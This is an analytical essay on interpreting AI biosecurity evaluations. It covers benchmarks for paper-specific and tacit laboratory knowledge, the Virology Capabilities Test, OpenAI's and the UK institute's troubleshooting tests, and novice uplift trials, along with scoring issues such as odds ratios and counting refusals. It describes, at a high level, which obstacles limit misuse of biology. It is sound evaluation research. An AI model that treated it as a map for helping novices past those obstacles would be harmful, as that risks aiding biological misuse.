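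(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.9%

A pass barely changes the evaluator's opinion. If the model fails, the chance becomes:

(0.10 × 0.01) ÷ (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 1.1%

If a model fails the test, the estimated risk falls by about 90%, so the test is mainly useful for ruling out danger. Epoch AI likewise calls good scores on the public benchmarks "highly ambiguous".

A failure is reassuring only if a dangerous model would almost never fail. That is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary model, because one that doesn't know basic biology is unlikely to guide anyone through advanced work. It is less reasonable if the developer has used WMDP to train the model to forget the answers, because the model may then fail those questions but still know a good deal that they don't cover. A model that can search the web may also be able to look up what it has forgotten, so evaluators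 need to test it with the tools its users will have. If 20% of dangerous models would fail for reasons like these, a failure in the example would raise the estimate from 10% to about 18%, so the test would no longer rule anything out.

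## Knowledge found only in specific papers

Evaluators who grade questions by source treat paper-specific knowledge as a stronger sign of risk than textbook knowledge because people have trouble accessing it, even though it is public. This assumption is much less reliable for models that can search the web.

An answer may be published in a paper without a particular person being able to find the paper, recognise it as the right one, or apply what it reports. Suppose a home baker wants to know why one flour makes flatter loaves than another, and a cereal-science paper has the answer. The baker searches for "flour" and "flat bread" but may miss the paper because its title uses the name of a protein. If they do find it, they still have to check whether it studied the kind of wheat they use, and then turn a table of measurements into a change to the recipe.

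A model could help at any of these points, but an evaluator would have to interpret the help differently at each. If the hard part is finding the paper, the model is helping with search, and another good search tool might work as well. Search alone adds little when the paper is hard to apply, so the evaluator then has to test something closer to teaching or planning.

### Models that search

Biology papers are hard to search partly because a gene, its protein and a related disease may each have several names, so a search for one name misses papers that use another. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, describes this problem and a tool that uses a language model to turn a question in ordinary language into up to seven searches. The tool collects up to 50 articles from each search and returns the relevant sentences, so the user doesn't need to know the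 technical vocabulary or spend time reading the papers.

The tool's developers tested it on LitQA2, a set of questions whose answers appear in the full text of a research paper but not in its abstract. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about eight percentage points higher with the tool than with ordinary web search, so the score depends on the quality of the search as well as on whether the model can search.

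An evaluator who tests a model with search turned off might conclude that it lacks paper-specific knowledge, even if it could look up many of the answers with search turned on. When a model can search, its user may be able to get a fact from one obscure paper nearly as easily as a fact found in every textbook. The distinction between textbook and paper-specific knowledge then depends more on the model's tools than on what it learned in training.

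Europe PMC, the database behind the search tool, holds 40.7 million abstracts but only 11.9 million full-text articles. When the full text is missing, the tool can read only the abstract, which by design isn't enough to answer a LitQA2 question.

Models have been good at this kind of work since at least 2024. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and Laurent, 2024) introduced LitQA2 along with PaperQA2, a system that searches and reads papers. PaperQA2 matched or beat subject experts on three literature tasks, although the experts had the whole internet and as much time as they wanted. It was less dependable at judging what it read. Human experts agreed with 70% of the contradictions it reported between biology papers.

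An evaluator's search setup can also make finding a paper look too easy. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, used LitQA2 to test for information that usually requires a specific paper. Scores were dramatically higher when the model had the PaperQA2 tool than when it had no help. But the assessors had stocked the tool's library with all the papers the questions came from. The model still had to write a query and pick out the right paper, which is easier than finding it among millions.

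### LAB-Bench and LABBench2

LitQA2 is part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of practical biology research tasks, most of them multiple-choice. Models later came close to the maximum score on some parts of LAB-Bench. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with more than 1,900 harder tasks. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new benchmark for the types of task that both cover.

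For most of the literature tasks, biologists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote questions from particular papers. Reviewers checked that no other source would answer a question and that none contradicted the answer. These questions test paper-specific knowledge more strictly than AISI's advanced areas in 2024, which mixed knowledge from papers with laboratory experience.

The questions about figures and tables come closest to separating the steps. Laurent and colleagues set them in three versions. In the first, the model gets an image of the figure and only has to read it. In the second, it gets the whole paper and must also locate the figure. In the hardest version, it gets only the question and must also find the paper. Scores fell with each added step. The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were impressive at reading a figure they were given but much worse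 at finding the right one themselves.

Search helped a great deal with questions about the main text of papers, patents and clinical trials. It helped less with figures, databases and supplementary files. Database questions remained among the hardest in the benchmark even with tools. Laurent and colleagues suspect that supplementary files are difficult largely because they come in many file types, from PDFs to spreadsheets.

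Models were much less likely to find a detail in a supplementary spreadsheet than a sentence in the paper's main text, although both are equally public. An evaluator who labels both "paper-specific" and reports one average would hide most of this difference. The evaluator would also need to report which tools the model had, since Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *BioMedArena* that the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark in different papers because the testers set it up differently.

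LABBench2 is also meant to test whether a model can tell that a paper is the wrong one. The model has to explain why experts left a study out of a systematic review, which is a survey of all the evidence on a question. This is useful, but the question reveals that something is wrong with the study, which a novice usually wouldn't be told. The test of claims in *EMBL AI Librarian* is closer to a novice's situation, because the system has to decide whether the literature supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it uncertain. One system agreed with the experts on 75% of 419 claims using its original search, and on 80% using the new tool.

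The retrieval scores probably overstate how well the models find papers for someone who doesn't already know roughly what to ask. LABBench2's reviewers made sure that each question contained enough information to identify its source, and people who don't know a field rarely ask questions that precise.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Nobody used the models' answers in those tests. In February 2026, the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* with university researchers. The study measured what happened when novices used models' answers. "In silico" means on a computer, and the study included no laboratory work.

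The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered short questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single longer task, either with models or without. Participants working without models could search the internet but had to avoid search engines' AI summaries. Those working with models could choose from several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The eight task sets had time limits ranging from an hour and a half for most short questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

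Chan and colleagues cite this study for the claim that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or about 3.4 times as high. This is a large gain, but novices with models were still wrong most of the time.

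On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' average score rose from 5.1% without language models to 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. The study had expert scores for four task sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The exception was a test of molecular biology techniques, where the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The extra time may explain some of the lead over the experts, but it can't explain the gap between the two groups of novices, because both had it. The study also relied on ten people for its short questions. Some participants had experience of testing or prompting language models, so the average person might have gained less from the same models.

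Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, but a few novices found some of its questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

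Users often fail to get a correct answer that a model can produce. They may ask the wrong question, or get two different answers and choose the worse one. About half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, even though 83.1% tried to check the models' answers. When people in the model group said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A model's score on paper-specific questions is therefore a poor estimate of a novice's score with that model, and in this study it was usually too high.

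The study also found that 89.6% of participants with models didn't indicate any difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards, because it counts people who didn't mention a problem.

### When people already had the paper

On the longest task, a multi-part problem in virology, the group with only the internet averaged 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given both groups the published paper that described the method behind the task, and up to two hours to study it before they began. The group with models did better on all seven of the other task sets.

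The study's explanation is that the paper had changed the task from "literature discovery to paper interpretation". Scale Labs likewise says in its summary that supplying the paper probably reduced the benefit of having a model. If this is right, models may help novices on other tasks in good part by finding the source. That would fit the gains from search on LABBench2's literature questions and support the premise that paper-specific knowledge is hard to find without a model. A teacher or colleague who could name the right paper might then provide much of the same benefit.

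However, nobody did this task without the paper. To measure the value of finding it, the researchers would have needed four groups: with and without models, and with and without the paper. If m is the average score with models and c the average with only the internet, the quantity of interest is:

(m − c without the paper) − (m − c with the paper)

The study measured m − c only with the paper, and the result was −4.8 points. The gains on other task sets can't substitute for a measurement of m − c without the paper, because those tasks differed in subject, format and marking.

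The estimate is also very imprecise, since only about 15 people did the task. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented but plausible figure), the 95% interval would run from about 27 points worse with models to about 18 points better, so a substantial benefit could easily have gone undetected.

The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, which affected three of the ten marking criteria for the final part. When they tested four models on the task without participants, two refused most or all of the prompts. If models also refused participants' prompts, that alone could have reduced the gain. The averages also combine mixed results, since people with models did better on one of the six parts and worse on three.

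Other results in the study suggest that models did more than find sources. The share of responses in which participants corrected major errors was an estimated 37 percentage points higher with models, although the interval was very wide (about 6 to 67 points). The researchers thought that error correction might explain the better scores more than information gathering did. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, followed by finding information. The virology task is a good reason to run the four-group experiment, but evaluators can't use it to determine how much of a model's value comes from search.

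### The UK institute's long-form tasks

Applying research papers usually means producing a plan. AISI tests this with long-form tasks, in which a model has to write a complete protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a piece of laboratory work. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain in *Long-Form Tasks* that a good answer is about ten times as long as one in an ordinary question set and would take a human expert several hours. Many published methods often lead to the same result, so the model has to choose among them and make its choices fit together.

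Experts write a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes every requirement of the levels below it. A protocol that scores 5 or more counts as feasible; a lower score means it lacks something essential and would fail without correction. A single omission can hold an otherwise excellent protocol at 2, so the institute also awards partial credit for everything the protocol gets right. A language model marks each answer ten times and reports the median score.

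The institute runs each task in three ways: with no outside information, with web search, and with relevant papers that experts have chosen and placed in the model's instructions. The papers stand in for a perfect search, so this design is close to the experiment missing from the Scale AI study, but it tests models instead of people. On a harmless task about modifying a petunia, outside information made no significant difference to OpenAI's o1-preview, but the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 30% higher with the papers. It seems that o1-preview had either learned the necessary information in training or could infer it. Two models from 2024 on one task are limited evidence, but the result suggests that a paper one model needs can be redundant for another.

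The automated marker rated 86% of o1-preview's answers as feasible, which is probably too high. When experts checked a small sample of the answers rated feasible, they lowered more than 70% of the scores. The lowered scores did not necessarily fall below 5, and many of the disagreements concerned one requirement that the marker had applied leniently. Pencharz and colleagues were unsure how much that requirement mattered. They also note that the marker can't check facts, and that a valid method may score badly if the experts who wrote the rubric didn't think of it.

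AISI later reported that models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and that it had tested a selection of protocols in a laboratory to check the rubric's scores. It also found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for non-experts who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

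Readers could easily take this to mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If p₀ is the success rate with only the internet and p₁ is the rate with a model, the odds ratio is:

OR = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

When success is rare, 1 − p₀ and 1 − p₁ are both close to 1, so the odds ratio is nearly the same as p₁ ÷ p₀. The difference between them grows as success becomes more common. AISI gives the odds ratio but not the two success rates, so the rates below are invented to give an odds ratio of 4.7 in every row.

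| Success with internet only | Success with a model | Ratio of success rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 points |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 | 37 points |
| 60% | 88% | 1.5 | 28 points |

If one person in a hundred could write a feasible protocol unaided, fewer than five in a hundred could with the model's help. If three in ten could unaided, about two-thirds could with the model's help. The odds ratio is the same in both cases, but an official deciding whether to require stronger safeguards might respond to them very differently.

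The odds ratio also measures success at writing a feasible protocol, not at carrying it out. Pencharz and colleagues point out that text-based tasks leave out the trial and error of real experiments, and they are unsure whether a model's scores on long-form tasks predict how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

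## Knowledge that comes from laboratory experience

The top level of a graded evaluation covers knowledge from laboratory experience, much of which is tacit, or hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea of tacit knowing, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't explain how.

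Scientists can also have difficulty reproducing a measurement from written accounts. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a measurement on sapphire crystals that a team at Moscow State University had been making for 20 years. Western scientists had so much trouble reproducing it that they came to doubt the Russian results. They trusted the results again only after scientists from both sides made the measurement together, which suggests that the written accounts had left out something important.

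Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why it hasn't been written down. People could describe relational tacit knowledge if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to ride a bicycle. Riders can't describe what they do, although researchers might eventually work it out. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a society, such as the unwritten rules for using a language, and Collins thinks nobody knows how to make it explicit.

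In research on biological risk, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) uses a similar division into weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down, or has written down somewhere hard to find. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skill. Communal tacit knowledge is the coordinated expertise of a group. The authors think it can in principle count as weak or somatic, which makes it less mysterious than Collins's collective tacit knowledge.

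A bakery has all three kinds of tacit knowledge. A baker may know that the back of the oven runs hot but never have thought to write it down, which is weak tacit knowledge. The skill of shaping a loaf is somatic. The night and morning shifts may know between them how to time a large order, although no single baker could do it alone, which is communal knowledge.

Tacit knowledge can also become partly explicit once someone has watched an expert closely enough. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine in 1985, its engineers could not reproduce a master baker's kneading. One of the developers, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed with a hotel's head baker and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then spent a year building a machine that could reproduce this motion.

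### What a written question can test

A written test of laboratory experience mostly covers weak tacit knowledge, because its answers must be in words. A model that advised an apprentice to twist the dough would get full marks, but the test would not show whether the apprentice could follow that advice.

Questions with pictures can test a little more tacit knowledge than text questions can. An experienced baker shown a photograph of a flat loaf might answer "underproofed" without being able to explain how they could tell. A model that gives the same answer has matched a judgement that perhaps nobody has fully described. But a beginner in a real kitchen has to notice the problem unprompted, and may need to smell or touch the dough.

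A correct answer also does not show where the model got the knowledge. The model may have learned it from an obscure discussion in its training data, in which case at least part of it had been written down. Or it may have worked the answer out from general principles, as an able student might. In both cases the answer depends less on laboratory experience than the question's label suggests, but it could still be valuable to someone who can neither find the discussion nor reason as well.

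### The dispute over the barrier

People who doubt that language models raise biological risk by much often point to tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on past weapons programmes, is a standard reference for the view that expertise and organisation are serious obstacles. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, on the website Second Thoughts, makes a similar case about AI.

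Olvera argues that instructions have been available for decades and finding them "isn't the hard part". Biologists learn more like plumbers and surgeons, by failing repeatedly alongside someone who has done the work for years. A protocol may include an instruction to do something gently, but how gently depends on details that an experienced person judges by feel. A beginner who gets it wrong may not know why the work failed. If this is right, a model that only makes information easier to find removes a fairly small obstacle, at least until laboratory robots can do more of the work.

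The essay gives examples but no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how typical the examples are. A commenter with laboratory experience called the account "a slight exaggeration". The commenter thought that basic coordination is enough for the vast majority of such work, and that introductory courses teach some of the checks the essay presents as expert intuition.

Jia and colleagues, scientists at SecureBio, accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but object that "tacit knowledge" has become one label for skills of very different difficulty. They arrange these skills on a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgement. They estimate that people learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. To show how common the basic skills are, they cite the estimated 131,500 degrees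 in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition, each year.

Those students had teachers, equipped laboratories and classmates to ask. Their numbers show that many people can be taught basic skills, but they are much weaker evidence about someone working alone. The estimates for unsupervised learning address this more directly, but they are the judgements of experienced scientists, who may have forgotten how long things took them as beginners.

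Olvera disagrees with Jia and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think that good judgement takes years to develop. They disagree about how hard the basic skills are and how far security can rely on a lack of experience. Laboratory trials with novices can test how hard those skills are.

Easy skills can also add up to a hard project, as some invented numbers show. If a piece of laboratory work has 20 routine steps and a beginner gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is:

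0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Now suppose the beginner notices every mistake and can repeat the step once. The chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and the chance of finishing becomes:

0.9975²⁰ ≈ 95%

The second calculation assumes the beginner has the same manual skill as in the first, so the whole improvement comes from noticing mistakes and being able to try again. The second figure is too optimistic, because in practice a mistake may not show until much later or may ruin material that is hard to replace. But the improvement explains why evaluators are so interested in troubleshooting questions.

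Brent and McKelvey, in their 2025 RAND paper, go further than the SecureBio scientists. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary by a University of Virginia writer, they want evaluators to stop presuming that producing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They reason that knowledge is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words, so they propose breaking tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and asking whether a model could give spoken or written guidance on each.

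The main case study is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no real scientific training but completed demanding chemical work using information from the internet. His notes show that he had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems as well as follow instructions. This is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes manage without an apprenticeship. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. It also comes from chemistry, and the obstacles in biology may be different.

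Matsushita found that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, but it doesn't follow that all of it can, or that the words are enough. Someone who has read about the baker's twist still has to practise it. A more plausible argument is that good advice shortens the practice, as a coach does for most people learning to swim.

The uplift from a language model depends on how strong a barrier inexperience is. Breivik had the internet but no modern language model. If determined beginners like him can already learn what they need from courses, videos and websites, the existing danger is greater than the sceptics think, but a model adds less to it. If inexperience is a strong barrier, the existing danger is smaller, and a model that could supply the missing know-how would add more. Someone who thinks the barrier is weak therefore has reason to worry about biological misuse in general, but would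 need separate evidence that models add much to the risk.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI worked with the contractor Gryphon Scientific to write 60 multiple-choice questions whose answers are meant to be hard to look up, and kept the questions unpublished. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tacit-knowledge questions should be obscure to anyone outside the field, who would have to track down a paper's author or know someone who works on the subject. Only people who have tried the protocol themselves should know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

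Under this definition, an answer can be "tacit" even if it is short and easy to state, as long as few people know it. The set therefore tests weak tacit knowledge. Its format makes the test even easier, because the model only has to recognise the right answer among four options.

OpenAI gives two expert baselines for the set. A PhD expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. The consensus baseline, which uses the experts' most common answer to each question, is 80%.

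A group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If 15 experts each answered 60% of questions correctly and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be right on about 79% of questions. The 80% baseline is therefore close to the score someone could get by polling a group of specialists. A model that scored 70% would miss that baseline but still outscore most of the individual experts. The 63% baseline may be more relevant for an evaluator worried about a beginner with no expert to ask. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63% and none scored above 80%.

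The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, are harder to interpret because the model refused so many of the questions. Astra's raw score was 63.3%, or 38 of 60. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every partial, deliberately safe answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 of 60. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own calculations. If c is the share of questions a model answers correctly and r is the share it refuses, the three methods are:

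- refusals count as wrong: c
- refusals left out: c ÷ (1 − r)
- refusals count as correct: c + r

If the 16 questions that separate Astra's two scores were its only refusals, these methods give 63%, 86% and 90%. Only the lowest score is below the 80% threshold, so whether Astra passes depends on the method. To reach 80%, or 48 of 60, it would have needed to know the answers to ten of the 16 questions it refused. That is quite likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the refused questions may have been harder.

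Counting refusals as correct is a reasonable way to avoid underestimating a model, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability. Testing a version of the same model trained not to refuse would give a clearer measure of its ability.

OpenAI built a second set, TroubleshootingBench, around procedures that are not available online. Biologists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, describing a realistic mistake and the resulting failure, and other experts reviewed the questions. Twelve more PhD experts answered questions to provide a baseline. Their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, roughly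 the third-best of the 12.

OpenAI also uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a set of 108 LAB-Bench questions about common published protocols altered to contain serious errors. This allows a rough comparison of model performance on published and unpublished procedures.

| Test | Source of the questions | Expert threshold | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
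| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Experts' own unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answers known to people in the field or those who have done the work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra did worse on ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols, than on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones, both in its raw score and compared with the experts. It scored about three-quarters of the expert threshold on ProtocolQA and about a third above the threshold on TroubleshootingBench. If knowledge from experience were harder for models than published knowledge, Astra should have done better on ProtocolQA.

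This result shows that an evaluator can't assume a question is harder for a model just because fewer people know the answer. It doesn't prove that questions about laboratory experience are easier for models than questions about papers, because the tests had different questions and different experts, and a low expert score may partly reflect scientists answering questions outside their specialities. Epoch AI also doubts that the artificial errors in ProtocolQA resemble real ones, and points out that a real user could look up the correct protocol.

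OpenAI now thinks that the multiple-choice set could be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, and is considering retiring both. A score of 48% may be close to the highest achievable, because the same failure can have several plausible causes and the marking guide may accept only the one its author had in mind. If so, even a perfect scientist would score well below 100%. A test can also stop being useful to a developer once every new model passes the threshold, even if it could still distinguish between models.

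### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known attempt to measure practical laboratory knowledge with written questions. SecureBio describes it as its "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark". Most of its 322 questions are about troubleshooting experiments, and some include images. SecureBio chose methods that could be misused but left out openly hazardous material. Virologists, including PhD candidates, wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work.

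Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone guessing would get about one in 16 four-statement questions right, and about one in 1,000 ten-statement questions.

The experts' average of 22.1% comes from 36 virologists who answered questions in their own sub-areas, so VCT is a fairer comparison with specialists than a test that gives everyone the same mix of topics. OpenAI reports that the virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%.

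Models now score well above the experts. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in mid-2025, at 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next model. GPT-6 Astra then scored 57.8% in SecureBio's tests for OpenAI, the highest score SecureBio had seen by September, and 57.7% on a second version of the test.

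Astra's score is 2.6 times the experts' average, but the scoring rule exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Suppose every question had six statements and a test-taker had the same chance s of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right would be s⁶. An average of 22.1% would then correspond to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and a score of 57.8% to about 91%. Astra would still be clearly better, but its lead would be 13 percentage points per statement, compared with 36 per question.

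All-or-nothing scoring can be reasonable for laboratory advice, since one bad suggestion among several good ones may ruin an experiment. It is less suitable for estimating how much a model's knowledge exceeds an expert's.

Scores from different versions of the test are also hard to compare. OpenAI's 2025 results came from 350 SecureBio virology questions, and OpenAI put the human average on them at 40%, nearly twice the later figure. Epoch AI says that evaluators can also use VCT in ordinary multiple-choice or open-answer form, and that both are easier for models than selecting every true statement. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report from November, uses only the text questions from a 279-question version, leaving out the 172 that need images. Its results therefore don't measure whether the model can interpret what someone sees in a laboratory.

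### The UK institute's troubleshooting questions

AISI tests troubleshooting with both text and image questions. The text questions are part of its Biology QA and Chemistry QA sets and describe common experimental problems. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. AISI first saw a model outscore the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model it tested did.

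The best systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts on troubleshooting in relative terms, which works out to roughly 83% in biology, where the experts averaged 44%. The best score on the full Biology QA set was about 61%, so the leading models seem to have been better at troubleshooting than at the other questions. The experts also did better on biology troubleshooting than on the full set, where they averaged 38%, but the models' lead over them was larger on troubleshooting.

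This result is surprising in the same way as OpenAI's, and there are two possible explanations. Models may have absorbed much of what scientists learn from experience, perhaps from forum posts, manuals and theses that few people read. Or the questions may cover the part of troubleshooting that a knowledgeable person can reason out without laboratory experience. Common problems are especially likely to have been discussed in writing. Jia and colleagues rate recognising familiar failures with documented remedies as much easier than diagnosing new ones. A test that combined the two in one troubleshooting score could show rapid progress even if models had improved only on the familiar failures.

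A high score is more worrying under the first explanation than under the second, but the scores alone can't show which is right. An evaluator could learn more by labelling each question by whether anyone had documented the failure, and comparing models with people who know the theory but have never done the experiment. If those people did nearly as well as experienced scientists, the questions would be testing reasoning more than experience.

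AISI's image questions are closer to a novice's situation. They are based on problems a novice might have when following a protocol, such as reading an instrument or deciding whether a sample is contaminated, and are worded the way a novice would ask for help. AISI grouped them into three tasks, on which the experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. Until shortly before the report, models' answers were far worse than the advice a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could give. AISI first saw models beat the experts in mid-2025.

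That result matters to the dispute over tacit knowledge because recognising things by eye was one of the examples of expertise that instructions can't convey. A beginner who can photograph a result and get a better interpretation than an expert's no longer needs to have seen hundreds of similar results. They still have to prepare the sample well enough for the photograph to be useful. The result also comes from only three tasks, which are a small part of laboratory work.

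### Physical skill

Epoch AI considers VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, partly because its questions target practical knowledge that people shouldn't be able to find online. It wrote that beating experts on VCT lends "special credibility" to the claim that models could help amateurs, but it remained sceptical of inferring uplift from any test in this kind of format.

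Epoch AI's main reservation is that written tests generally don't measure somatic tacit knowledge, meaning physical skill that is hard to put into words. Someone who believes that a lack of this skill holds beginners back could accept every score above and remain unconvinced of the risk. Epoch AI thinks this objection is at least somewhat overstated. It notes that expert virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that people who worry about tacit knowledge in general should still change their minds somewhat when models master the parts that can be written down.

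That is a fair reply to someone who uses "tacit knowledge" to mean everything experience teaches. It is weaker against a sceptic who always meant physical skill, because no written test score could support or undermine that view. *Beam Model Technical Report* takes a similarly limited view of VCT, saying that it measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

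The written tests don't fully measure scientific judgement, just as they don't fully measure physical skill. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. When SecureBio's own scientists worked with a version of the model that had no safeguards, they found that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because of "limitations in judgement and perspective". They assessed it in conversation and at a computer, so its inability to do physical work can't explain this finding. A test question gives the model a well-defined problem and the relevant facts, while in an open-ended project someone has to decide which problem to work on and when to distrust an answer. Experienced scientists also learn to make these decisions, and a model can outscore them on VCT without being able to do so.

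## Trials with novices in real laboratories

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner with o3 would get further in a laboratory than one with a search engine. Righetti helped Active Site, a research nonprofit, test this in the 153-participant trial that Chan and colleagues cite, the largest public trial of its kind. The trial's results were much less striking than those of the computer-only study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, although both used models from mid-2025.

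### How Active Site ran the trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more biology than the average person. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks between June and August 2025.

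The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group could watch videos and read forums but not ask anyone for help. The researchers blocked language models for this group, including AI summaries in search results. Four of the group's 76 members later admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

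Participants had five tasks. The warm-up was measuring small amounts of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represent part of the work of making a virus in a laboratory. The last was measuring genetic material. For each task, participants got a goal and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out what to use. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had made them.

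Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. This prevented them from later choosing whichever measure gave the most interesting result.

### What the two groups achieved

Four people with language models and five with only the internet completed the core sequence. The success rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

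| Task | Internet only | Model and internet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | +4 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +14 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | +6 |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | +3 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

A one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from the models, gave a p-value of 0.759 for the core sequence. If the models made no difference, the model group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four. The trial therefore provides no evidence that models helped people finish the sequence, though this does not show that they didn't help.

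None of the differences on the later tasks was statistically significant in the full group. The difference for growing cells was close to significant (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). I would not put much weight on this subgroup comparison.

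 Leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways, and the researchers made many comparisons.

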